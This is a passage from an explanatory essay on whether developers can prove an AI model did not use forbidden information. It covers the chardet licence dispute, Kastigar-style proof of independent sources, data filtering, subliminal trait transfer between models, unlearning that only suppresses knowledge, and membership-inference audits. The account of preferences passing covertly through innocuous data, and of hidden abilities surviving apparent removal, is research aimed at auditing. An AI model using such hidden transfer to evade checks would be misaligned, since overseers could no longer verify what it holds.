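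Nobody has publicly identified any protected expression from the old versions in chardet 7. Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the LGPL, gave this as his reason for seeing no basis to require the LGPL, in a comment that Willison quotes. The open-source lawyer Heather Meeker writes in *The Chardet Controversy* that he is probably right. So far, Pilgrim has shown access to the old code, but not that anything the law protects was copied. That doesn't make the new version independent of the old one. Claude may have written a better detector because it had learned from chardet which mistakes to avoid, and no similarity score would detect that.

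Meeker also suggests that AI can help with clean rooms by acting as a neutral go-between for the people who write the specification and those who write the code. This could work for a company's private source code, which a model has probably never seen. It works badly for chardet, because the model could already describe the original code from memory.

### Legal developments since March 2026

No court has ruled on the chardet rewrite. Blanchard later moved the library to 0BSD, a licence with fewer conditions than MIT, to avoid the separate question of whether anyone can own copyright in code that a model wrote.

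The closest ruling came from the Ninth Circuit in September. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), programmers complained that GitHub's coding assistant Copilot sometimes reproduced their open-source code without its copyright notices and licence terms. They sued under a law that forbids removing or altering such information. Judge Eric Miller wrote that Copilot creates new works that never contained the information, rather than removing it from existing copies. The programmers also argued that the defendants had removed the notices when preparing the training data, but the court refused to consider this argument because it was raised too late.

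The ruling leaves open whether a model's output infringes copyright. The complaint included examples of nearly word-for-word copies, but by then it had no claim for copyright infringement, only this one and two for breach of contract. The court therefore had no reason to ask whether Copilot's "new works" were copies in the ordinary sense.

Developers have also begun to rewrite commercial software. *Recreating Adobe* (Guadamuz, 2026) describes how Brandon Thomas reportedly used Claude Opus 5.5 to recreate seven Adobe programs, including Photoshop. Thomas calls them clean-room versions, built from public specifications and from watching how Adobe's programs behave. Nobody outside the project has checked the process. It may be cleaner than chardet's in one respect, because Adobe keeps its source code private, so the model is less likely to have been trained on it. When Guadamuz asked the same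 model about its abilities, it answered that it can't always tell whether its code resembles code from its training.

In November 2026, Walled Culture's *As predicted, it's happening* described lawsuits over such clones as still to come. Some projects are already responding. That same month, Asahi Linux, which adapts Linux to Apple's own chips, switched from the MIT licence to the GPL after finding what it considered licence laundering with the help of language models, according to Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026).

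### A stricter test: the wholly independent source

In copyright law, the owner has to prove copying. In American criminal law, when the government has compelled someone to testify, prosecutors have to prove that they didn't use the testimony against that person. The Fifth Amendment lets people refuse to give testimony that could incriminate them, but the government can compel them to testify if it promises not to use what they say against them. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that this promise must cover indirect uses too, such as following up a lead. If prosecutors later charge the witness, they must prove, not merely assert, that all their evidence comes from "a legitimate source wholly independent of the compelled testimony."

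The *Kastigar* rule is much stricter than the one the Ninth Circuit applied to the stolen voicemail in *United States v. Smith*, where a lead from illegal information did not taint the evidence the SEC went on to gather. Under *Kastigar*, a lead is enough to taint the evidence that follows from it. However, prosecutors only have to prove an independent source on the balance of probabilities.

Oliver North's case extended the test to people who had only heard the testimony. North, a White House aide, testified to Congress on national television in 1987 about secret arms sales to Iran, under a promise of immunity. The prosecutors had expected this, so they sealed the evidence they had already collected and avoided watching him. A jury convicted North on three charges in 1989. But many of the trial witnesses had watched his testimony, and in *United States v. North* (1990) the D.C. Circuit held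 that a witness who uses immunized testimony to refresh or organize his own memories is using it, even if he honestly describes events he saw himself. The trial judge had to examine the evidence "line-by-line and item-by-item". In 1991 a central witness, the former national security adviser Robert McFarlane, said that North's testimony had influenced his own, and the prosecution dropped the case.

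A trained model is in much the same position as McFarlane. It has been exposed to the forbidden material, it may have learned the same things elsewhere, and it has no reliable way to tell which source its knowledge came from. A witness can at least try to tell, but courts don't always accept the answer. In *United States v. Allen* (2017), the Second Circuit threw out the convictions of two former Rabobank traders because a key witness had read testimony that British regulators had compelled them to give. The witness denied that it had affected him, but his account had changed after he read it, and the court held that a general denial was not enough.

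### What a developer would have to produce

No court has applied *Kastigar* to a model, and the rule exists to protect people from being forced to incriminate themselves. It is still a useful standard for what would count as proof of non-use.

A developer could do what North's prosecutors did and seal the evidence in advance. Suppose the bank had stored a dated, tamper-proof copy of its model from before the fine-tuning. If that copy answers the trader's question by recommending B for the same reasons and with the same confidence, the bank has a source for the advice that is wholly independent of the memo. If it recommends holding, the bank has failed the test. In chardet's case, the dated commits from February 25 serve the same purpose for the file that the subagents read two days later.

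If chardet was in a model's training data, the developer can't show that the model wrote a detector independently unless they train another model without any version of chardet, including the many copies and modified versions in other projects. They would then need to have that model write a detector from the same specification many times, because models' answers vary. Even a very low influence score would not be enough, because it would only amount to a denial of taint, and *Kastigar* requires affirmative proof of an independent source. The developer can't find that source in the model's weights either.

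The developer would also have to account for the people involved. If the clean model produces twenty recommendations and a banker who knows about the deal picks which one to pass on, the secret has affected the advice. The court would need to know who wrote the prompts, who saw the outputs, who chose among them, and what each person knew. Blanchard published his full transcripts, and they show that he wrote the specification after working on the old code for more than a decade.

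Few developers could meet this standard for a large commercial model, and it would be excessive for most purposes. A copyright owner, for example, has no claim to the ideas a model picked up from a program. But a developer needs roughly this evidence to claim that information was certainly not used, rather than that nobody can show it was.

### The disputed enzyme discovery

The dispute between Anthropic and Mario Rodríguez Mestre is about a fact of nature rather than a program. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 copies of Claude, working as agents for 21 hours, had found a pattern of repeated DNA in viruses that infect bacteria, next to the gene for a known enzyme. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the model with the discovery, "with only high-level direction from our scientists." The agents collected more than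 200,000 related enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20 of them.

Mestre had stored drafts of his dissertation and unpublished analyses of these systems in a private Claude account. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), he at first wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from his conversations, and said he would stop using Claude despite the company's denial. By October he was more cautious. In a CNN interview relayed by Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), he called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" but did not accuse the company of taking his work on purpose, and said he couldn't prove that it had. He thought it more likely that the search had relied on more prior knowledge and human guidance than Anthropic suggested.

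Anthropic denies that it trained Claude on such conversations or that its biology team could read them. It has also published evidence of how the discovery happened. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the session transcripts show Claude examining the DNA directly and noticing the unusual repeats. The researchers link this to signals inside the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA.

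Mestre has good evidence of opportunity, at least in the loose sense that his work was on Anthropic's computers, and he says the findings match. But similarity is weaker evidence here than it was for Harrison's song, because the repeats exist in the viruses, and two groups searching the same kind of public data may well find the same ones. A shared mistake would be much stronger evidence, such as the same wrong boundary for the repeats or the same omission from a list of viruses.

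The transcripts support Anthropic's account, but they can't settle the matter alone. If the agent was looking at raw DNA with a long row of repeats visible in it, it didn't need Mestre to notice them. Training could still have made it more likely to look beside that particular enzyme, or to judge the repeats important. The internal signals don't rule this out, because a model can respond to repeats in general and also have learned something about these in particular.

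Each possible route would need to be tested with different records. To check whether Mestre's work reached Mythos 5's weights, an auditor would need the list of sources in its training data, the date its training ended, and the results of a search for distinctive passages from his drafts. To check whether staff read his conversations, the auditor would need the logs of who opened them. To check Mestre's later suspicion that people guided the agents, the auditor would need the agents' first prompts, any later instructions, and notes showing how anyone chose among the 3,500 candidates and the 20 reports. Mestre would have to supply dated drafts and his exported conversations so that biologists could check how closely the two findings match and whether his came first.

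Anthropic could also run an experiment like NEC's by giving the same prompts and DNA data to a model whose training ended before Mestre first uploaded his work. If its agents kept flagging the same repeats, his conversations would not have been necessary for the discovery. If they didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, since an older model may be worse at biology.

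## Keeping information out of a model and taking it out

A developer can keep forbidden information out of the training data or try to remove it from the weights afterwards. Developers of date-limited models use the first approach, but documents are unusually easy to sort by date. Keeping out a topic or a secret is harder, because the developer has to recognize the documents that contain it, and a modern training collection can hold hundreds of millions of them.

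### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to build a model that knew ordinary biology but not the facts most relevant to biological weapons. They measured the result with a public test that uses harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones.

Their filter had two stages. First, a program searched each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the topic. About 92% of the main training collection contained too few of these terms to be flagged. A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then judged the rest. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed everything the blocklist had flagged, 8.4% of the collection.

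They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two versions of the test, but about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge. The researchers also tried to teach the filtered models the missing topic, using about 300 million tokens of text and up to 10,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. The filtered models resisted this throughout. In earlier work, safeguards that developers add to finished models had typically failed within several hundred steps.

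Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. They were weaker than other models of their size, so the result may not carry over to the best commercial models. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. A planned takeover is a precise fact that few documents mention, so filtering may work for the bank.

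In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered out individual tokens instead of whole documents. They wanted a model that knew biology but not medicine. Their program marked the medical tokens in each document, and they then either didn't train the model to predict those tokens or replaced them with a placeholder. With placeholders, their largest model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, it did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models.

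Token filtering has this advantage because a short fragment in an otherwise harmless document can still teach a model something. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. If only one sentence of the bank's memo mentions the deal, a token filter could delete it and keep the rest. But a filter for one secret deal has almost no examples to learn from, whereas a filter for medicine can learn from thousands of examples of medical writing. Somebody has to give the deal filter the companies' names, so the people who run it have to know the secret.

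### Facts pieced together from hints

Even a perfect filter removes only the text that states a fact, and a model may be able to work the fact out from what is left. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about places with made-up names, such as that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. One distance places the city somewhere on a circle, but distances from several cities leave only one possible location, which in this case was Paris. None of the statements named Paris, and every known city they mentioned was at least 2,000 km from it.

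The researchers trained ten copies of the model, each on about 5,000 statements for each of five hidden cities. When asked for a hidden city's real name, with no statements in the context, the models gave the right answer 56% of the time on average. They could also use the answer. When asked which food people commonly eat in the city, they gave the correct dish a probability of 57%, even though the other options came from neighboring countries.

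In another experiment, each document reported a single coin flip. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. The models' estimates were often inaccurate, but the researchers could use the probability a model gave to 80% to correctly identify which coin it had learned about for 30 of 32 models. So the models had combined evidence from many documents, each of which revealed almost nothing about the coin's bias.

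GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in its context instead of training it on them, and it essentially failed in the city experiment. This suggests that the trained model worked out the city during training rather than by recalling the statements when asked. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because training used far more statements and the researchers didn't let the model write out its reasoning.

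These experiments are from 2024, and Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of that time were unlikely to manage the more complex inferences that would matter for safety. Results varied a lot with the wording of the prompt, and the training data contained little except the hints. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task they compared, and current models are much more capable than either. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports another kind of inference, in which models can use facts from earlier training data to draw conclusions about examples that appear later in training. It also cites a finding that a model fine-tuned to behave in a certain way can describe that behavior.

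Suppose the bank's filter removes every document that mentions both A and B. Three documents about "Project Heron" might remain: a calendar entry for a meeting with A's finance director, a spreadsheet valuing an unnamed company with exactly B's revenue, and a receipt for a trip to B's home town. A colleague who saw all three would guess the deal immediately. It is less clear that a model would, because three documents are far fewer than the thousands of statements about each hidden city.

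### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's preferences from text that seems unrelated to those preferences, and called this subliminal learning.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls and ask it to continue short lists of numbers, such as 192, 437, 362. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format. Then they take another copy of the teacher's original model, called the student, and fine-tune it on the remaining lists. The student never receives the instruction about owls, but after fine-tuning it often names the owl as its favorite animal.

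In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect is fragile and depends on how the student is fine-tuned. Many researchers leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on, called an adapter. The adapter's rank limits how many independent changes it can make to each table of weights. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. A student that had learned to like wolves named them up to 50% of the time when the prompt opened with the same standard instruction as in training. Without that instruction, it named them about 13% of the time, compared with 9% for the original model.

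Feng and colleagues think the middling-rank result came from using the same training settings for every adapter. When they tuned the size of the training steps separately for each rank, the smallest adapters picked up the preference most strongly. With about 25,800 lists from a teacher that favored cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. But more lists strengthened the effect, so full fine-tuning may also produce it with far more data. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports the effect with full fine-tuning in a very small model.

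Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the models' shared starting point. If the teacher is a slightly changed copy of the student, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's answers moves its weights towards the teacher's, including the changes that came with the preference. This explanation predicts little or no transfer between unrelated models. Tang and colleagues tested that prediction on two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

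| What teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median rise in the animal's probability among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Neither starting weights nor order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared starting point makes the effect much stronger, but it isn't necessary. Part of the effect may come from how often the biased teacher used each number. The researchers tested this by drawing numbers at random to make new lists that matched only those frequencies. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

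Other results on unrelated models conflict. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of preferences for cats, dogs or tigers between an OLMo model and a Qwen model, in either direction. But in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), researchers told a Qwen teacher it was a different AI model, then trained students from Google's Gemma family on its answers after removing every AI model name. For all five identities tested, the student came to rank the teacher's assumed identity first. Switching to a different base model therefore probably weakens the effect, but developers can't count on it to prevent transfer.

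All these tests involve preferences or identities, and none shows a student learning a specific secret, such as a buyer's name, from a list of numbers. The closest risk for the bank is that a new model could pick up a more favorable view of B from practice answers written by the model trained on the memo, even if staff delete every answer that mentions B. In a related experiment by Feng and colleagues, a teacher with a preference for the United Kingdom answered ordinary questions, and students picked up the preference even though the researchers had removed every answer that referred to the country. Later work found that people can often spot subtle traces of the preference in the remaining answers, so a better filter might have caught some of it.

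### Exact unlearning: retraining only the affected part

If forbidden information is already in the weights, the developer has to change the model to remove it, which is called unlearning. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) defines unlearning as exact if it produces the same distribution of models as training without the data from the start. The definition refers to a distribution because training is partly random, so the same data can produce different models.

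Full retraining meets this definition but is expensive. Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the cost with a method called SISA, which limits how much of the model any one document can affect. Applied to the bank's million documents, it would work like this:

1. Divide the documents at random into 20 shards of 50,000, and divide each shard into 50 slices of 1,000.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, adding one slice at a time and saving a copy of the weights before each new slice.
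3. To answer a question, ask all 20 models and combine their answers, for example by majority vote.
4. To remove the memo, find its shard, go back to the copy saved just before its slice, and train again from there without the memo.

In symbols, the model for shard k has the weights θₖ that minimize the average loss over the shard's documents Dₖ:

average of L(z, θₖ) over all z in Dₖ.

Removing the memo changes Dₖ for one shard. The other 19 models were never trained on the memo, so they can stay as they are. The bank would have to repeat at most a twentieth of its training, and less if the memo was in a late slice.

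The savings shrink when several requests come in together, because the requests tend to hit different shards. In a test on shopping records with 20 shards, eight random deletion requests hit about seven shards on average, and Bourtoule and colleagues handled them 4.63 times faster than full retraining. With 18 requests on pictures of house numbers, the method was 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both tests. On ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs, the method was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by 19 points because each model had learned from too little data. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the drop in accuracy to about two points.

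SISA also has to be in place before training begins. Bogen and colleagues point out that developers can't apply such methods to models they trained in the usual way, and that nearly all of this work concerns models that classify things rather than write text. A bank that only fine-tunes a model has an easier option. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, mention variants that leave the main model unchanged and put everything that may need deleting into adapters. The bank could train one adapter for each deal and delete it when necessary. But if another deal's adapter had been trained on a document about the takeover, the secret would remain in that adapter.

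### Approximate unlearning: adjusting the finished weights

Approximate unlearning starts from the finished model and tries to bring it close to one that never saw the data, either in its weights or in its behavior. A common method is called gradient difference. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, write its objective as

minimize −L_forget(θ) + L_retain(θ).

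L_forget is the model's average loss on the text it should forget, and L_retain is its loss on text it should still handle well. The minus sign rewards the model for predicting the forgotten text badly. Each training step therefore changes the weights to

θ + η∇L_forget(θ) − η∇L_retain(θ),

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The middle term makes the forgotten text less likely, and the last term repairs the damage this does to everything else.

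Suppose the bank's model gives "B" a probability of 0.9 as the next word after "A will buy". The loss on that word is the negative logarithm of the probability, −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. The bank puts "A will buy B" in the forget set and some of its other documents in the retain set. After enough training steps, the probability may have fallen to 0.01, which gives a loss of about 4.6.

The formula has no stopping point. The loss grows without limit as B's probability approaches zero, so the method keeps pushing that probability down. But a clean model, one that had never seen the memo, might give B a probability of 0.03, as one of about thirty plausible targets. The bank ought to stop there, but it can't find that number without a clean model. Another method that Lee and colleagues tested pushes the model towards giving every possible next word the same probability. This method has a stopping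 point, but the result still differs from a clean model, which would give company names a higher probability than other words.

Gradient difference needs very little labeling or computation. In their main experiments, Lee and colleagues needed labels for less than 0.01% of the training data, and unlearning took only a short extra round of training. By comparison, SISA took between 22% and 74% as long as full retraining in tests. But gradient difference comes with no proof that the resulting model resembles a clean one, and Sarmasarkar and colleagues found that methods of this kind leave traces an auditor can detect.

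### Removal and suppression

Bogen and colleagues argue that "unlearning" covers two aims. Removal means the data no longer affects the weights, while suppression means the unwanted content no longer appears in the output. Gradient difference mainly suppresses content, and so do filters that check each answer before the user sees it.

Suppressing information doesn't remove it from a model, so it may still be in the weights and affect other answers. Filtering can also require the bank to store the secret in the filter, because the filter has to recognize answers about A's plan to buy B in order to block them.

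Removing data from a model's training set doesn't guarantee that the model can't produce similar content either. Bogen and colleagues mention an image generator trained without any unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. The model can still draw him because its training data included people's own photographs in which he appears. In their more worrying privacy example, a company retrains a model without one woman's records but keeps those of many people like her. If a user then enters her age and address, the model may still correctly infer something about her health. The company could also remove the similar records, but it is hard to say where to stop. Removing everything connected with Spiderman might mean removing comic books, spiders and the colors red and blue.

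Supporters of unlearning can reply that they never promised what these critics want. Under Bourtoule and colleagues' definition, the woman is entitled to a model that her data did not help to train. If that model can still predict her health from other people's records, her data is not the cause. This reply answers a complaint about the use of her records, but not a complaint that the model reveals private facts about her.

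Researchers who worry about dangerous knowledge try to remove an unwanted ability as a whole instead of particular documents. Lee and colleagues choose examples that represent the ability, try to remove it, and then test how easily it comes back. This avoids having to list every document, but the examples still have to cover everything that matters. Bogen and colleagues accept that unlearning can have limited benefits, and they want policymakers to judge it as a reasonable effort instead of a guarantee.

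Their objection matters less for insider trading than for copyright or privacy, because the bank only needs advice that doesn't depend on the secret, even if it's the same advice the secret would have led to.

### Forgotten knowledge that comes back

Suppression often doesn't last. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of text on a forbidden topic. At first it worked about as well as filtering. But when they fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, the circuit-breaking models quickly regained the forbidden knowledge, while the filtered models did not. Wikipedia articles chosen without regard to the topic are unlikely to have taught these models the answers, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Retraining a model on the forbidden topic would give weaker evidence of this, because the model might just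 be learning the topic again.

An ordinary update could therefore undo the bank's unlearning. If the bank suppressed the memo in March and fine-tuned the model on new documents in April, it would have to check the model again afterward.

Lee and colleagues asked whether the problem was only that current methods suppress too little. They trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a clean model on the English text alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the clean one on both languages until their outputs were almost identical. This match is closer than any real unlearning method could achieve, because real methods have no clean model to copy.

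They then trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, and the imitator learned it much faster than the clean model. The result was the same when the forbidden ability was multiplication and division. Two models can therefore behave almost identically while one still has the ability that was supposed to be removed. If a rule forbids holding the information, a company can't prove it complied just by showing that its model answers like a clean one.

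Filtering holds up better here too. Rathi and Radford found token filtering ten times as robust against retraining as a leading unlearning method.

### Distilling an unlearned model

Lee and colleagues also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to imitate the clean model. It learned Korean about as slowly as the clean model did. Copying the behavior into fresh weights seemed not to transfer the hidden ability.

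This suggested a remedy for developers who have no clean model to copy. They first suppress the unwanted ability with a method that takes little compute, then train a new model, with random starting weights, on the suppressed model's outputs. This second step is called distillation, and many developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. In the tests on Korean and arithmetic, the distilled models relearned the forbidden ability much more slowly than models that had only been through unlearning, and in some cases almost as slowly as models retrained without the data.

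Starting from random weights is nearly as expensive as training from scratch, so the researchers also tried damaging the old weights instead of discarding them. They set

new weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random noise,

where β sets the strength of the noise, and then trained this damaged model to imitate the suppressed one. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = 1 nothing of the old weights survives. A higher α made the unlearning more durable but needed more training afterwards. At the strongest settings the method resisted relearning as well as full retraining did, for 60% to 80% of the computation.

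These results come from small models that had learned one clearly separate ability, such as a language. With a more realistic model and a test of dangerous knowledge, the method still slowed relearning, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by almost five percent. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of distillation, which used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training.

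Distillation might also carry over some of what it is meant to remove. In the subliminal learning experiments, student models picked up preferences from a teacher's outputs even when the outputs didn't mention them. The risk should be lower if the student starts from random weights, since the effect is much stronger when student and teacher share a starting point. But partly damaged weights still have something in common with the teacher's. Lee and colleagues measured how fast abilities returned, so their results don't show whether a slight preference, such as one for B's shares, would survive distillation.

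### Removing the takeover from the bank's model

Suppose the bank applies gradient difference to the sentence in which the banker writes that A will buy B. The model stops completing the sentence and no longer names A when someone asks who will buy B. It may still have learned from the deal that B's shares are worth more than their current price, that companies like B are about to become expensive, or that C is likely to be bought next. None of these conclusions appears in the sentence. The bank could add them to the forget set, but only the ones it thought of, and it can't read a list of the model's conclusions from the weights.

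Deleting the sentence before training works better, because the model then has less to draw conclusions from. But the rest of the memo may explain how the buyer would pay for B, and other documents may hint at the deal. The bank should leave out every document about the deal, even one that uses a code name, as it should when testing for influence. If the bank leaves out enough, the model has nothing to infer the deal from, so the bank doesn't need to know what the model would have inferred.

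A bank that only fine-tuned its model can afford to repeat the fine-tuning without these documents, which counts as exact unlearning of them. If a large commercial model picked up a leaked memo in its first round of training, its developer would probably have to choose between suppression and distillation.

The bank also has to check what the old model wrote. If the new training data includes the old model's summaries of B's filings, the new model could learn the favorable view of B from them, even if no summary mentions the takeover.

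## Proving that information has been removed

Suppose the bank repeats its fine-tuning without the takeover documents and tells a regulator that its model no longer contains the secret. The new model looks just like the old one from the outside, so the regulator needs evidence that the bank's claim is true. The evidence available depends on what the regulator can inspect.

### Who needs proof and what they can inspect

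The bank can inspect everything, including the documents, the weights and the training records. It mainly needs to know whether its own method worked. A woman who asks a dating service to delete her profile usually sees only the answers the service's model gives her. A regulator or court may be able to demand the weights and training records, and can have an expert study them.

Many tests need the probability that the model gave to each token, but not the model's weights. A commercial product may not reveal those probabilities.

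The result can also depend on the test. Xue and colleagues cite research in which a model passed one test of unlearning and failed another. They warn that a developer could report only the results that suit it.

### Membership inference and its errors

The most common test is membership inference, which estimates whether a given record was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained a second model to distinguish a target model's predictions on its training data from its predictions on other data. The method worked on models they had built with commercial services from Google and Amazon.

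The simplest version for a language model uses the loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts a text. The tester guesses that the memo was in the training data if its loss is unusually low. But a standard legal disclaimer also has a low loss, whether or not the model trained on that copy. Better tests therefore adjust for how predictable the text is, for example by checking how much an ordinary file compressor can shrink it.

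Such a test is judged by its true-positive rate, the share of training documents it correctly flags, and its false-positive rate, the share of other documents it wrongly flags. A stricter threshold lowers both. Researchers often summarize the results for all thresholds with the AUC, the chance that the test scores a random training document higher than a random document from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

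### Weak results on language models

Early results looked much better than they were because researchers often used old Wikipedia articles as the training documents and articles written after the model's training as the documents it had not seen. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a simple word-counting program, which never consulted the model, caught 94.7% of the training articles at a false-positive rate of 5% because it had learned to recognize old articles.

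Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by testing models partway through training. Developers shuffle the training data, so documents from just before and just after that point differ only in whether the model has seen them. None of the six methods they tried did significantly better than chance on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. The highest true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1% was 2.5%, on the smallest model.

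Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that a document was in the training data or not. If the test flags the document, the probability rises from 50% to about 71%, but if it doesn't, the probability falls only to 49.6%. A negative result therefore gives a developer almost no evidence that the document is absent.

Other models and other kinds of data give somewhat better results. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion weights, after matching the two groups of documents for wording and, where possible, date and quality. The method that uses a file compressor reached the best average AUC, 0.68, scoring 0.59 on data from the first round of training and 0.78 on data from a later round. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to curated mathematics problems, which were much easier to detect than other text. Detection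 improved with model size up to 13 billion weights, but improved little more at 32 billion.

A stronger approach trains many reference models on random halves of a large collection, so that about half of them have seen any given document. The tester then checks whether the target model's loss on the document is more like that of the models that saw it or the models that didn't. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models to test this approach in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. It clearly beat chance, but the AUC stayed below 0.7 for models that saw each document once, as is common in large training runs. Going from 128 to 256 reference models improved the AUC by only 0.2%, so more computation would probably not have helped much.

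Repetition made a bigger difference. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. The bank's memo may therefore be easier to detect if the fine-tuning went over it several times. Training reference models is also practical for the bank, because it only has to repeat the fine-tuning. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could detect a document and how easily they could extract it, so the bank can't substitute one test for the other.

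Financial researchers have also hoped to use membership inference to find forecasts that a model had simply remembered. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *MemGuard-Alpha*, tested this on seven models and 50 large companies. For a fixed date, they checked whether the scores could distinguish models that had trained on data from that date from models that had not. The raw scores reached an AUC of up to 0.99. But the models' scores were on different scales, and after correcting for this the AUC fell to between 0.487 and 0.537, close to the 0.5 expected from chance. The paper withdraws an earlier version's claim that filtering out remembered forecasts improved trading results.

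### Using membership inference in court

Even a test with a good AUC could be challenged in court. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often flag documents that closely resemble a training document, as well as the training document itself. If the bank had trained on an earlier draft of the memo, a test might wrongly flag the final version. The bank's lawyers could show the judge this weakness by repeating the test on such drafts.

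Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) make a more general objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. To accuse a developer fairly, a data owner has to show that the test would rarely flag the document if the model had not trained on it. That requires versions of the model trained without the document, and an outsider can't produce these for a large commercial model. Comparing the document with newer ones is a poor substitute because they differ in other ways. Comparing it with unpublished drafts doesn't work either, because once a newspaper publishes an article, other websites quote it, and a model trained only on those websites may still prefer the published wording to the draft.

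This objection is convincing for an outsider with access to a commercial product, but it doesn't apply to a regulator who can make the bank repeat its fine-tuning.

Zhang and colleagues recommend planting a random marker in a document before anyone trains a model on it. Suppose a newspaper adds a random nine-digit number to an article and later checks how highly a model ranks that number among the billion possible ones. If the model never trained on the number, the chance that the number ranks in the top 1,000 is at most one in a million. If the number does rank that high, the model almost certainly trained on some copy of the article. Extracting a long passage of the article from the model can also show that it trained on a copy.

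These methods can prove that a document was present. They are much less useful to someone who wants to prove that it is gone.

### What certified unlearning promises

A developer could instead rely on a mathematical guarantee. Certified unlearning relaxes the definition of exact unlearning, so that the unlearned model need only be nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without the data. For every set S of possible models, it requires

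Pr[unlearned model is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model is in S] + δ,

and the same with the two models swapped. The number ε limits how much likelier any outcome can be under one procedure than under the other. The number δ is a small extra allowance. If both are zero, the unlearning is exact.

An auditor can turn this into a test. Let S be all the models in which some test finds signs of the memo. The test flags a share α of retrained models, which is its false-positive rate. The guarantee then says that it can flag unlearned models at a rate of at most

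e^ε × α + δ.

Suppose the bank claims that ε = 1 and δ = 0, and the test flags 1% of retrained models. If the claim is true, the test will flag at most e^1 × 1%, or about 2.7%, of unlearned models. If it really flags 10% of them, the claim is false. With δ = 0, a rate of 10% requires e^ε to be at least 10, so ε must be at least 2.3.

The auditor has to estimate the 10% rate from a limited number of runs. If the auditor unlearned the memo 100 times and the test flagged ten of the results, that would be strong evidence against the claim. If the true rate were 2.7%, ten or more flags would occur less than once in a thousand such audits, assuming the 1% figure is exact.

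The strength of the guarantee depends on both ε and δ. At ε = 5, the ceiling for the same test would be 148%, which rules out nothing. At δ = 0.1, the test could flag 10% of unlearned models even with ε = 0. The public therefore learns very little from a claim of "certified" unlearning that omits either number.

### Auditing the guarantee

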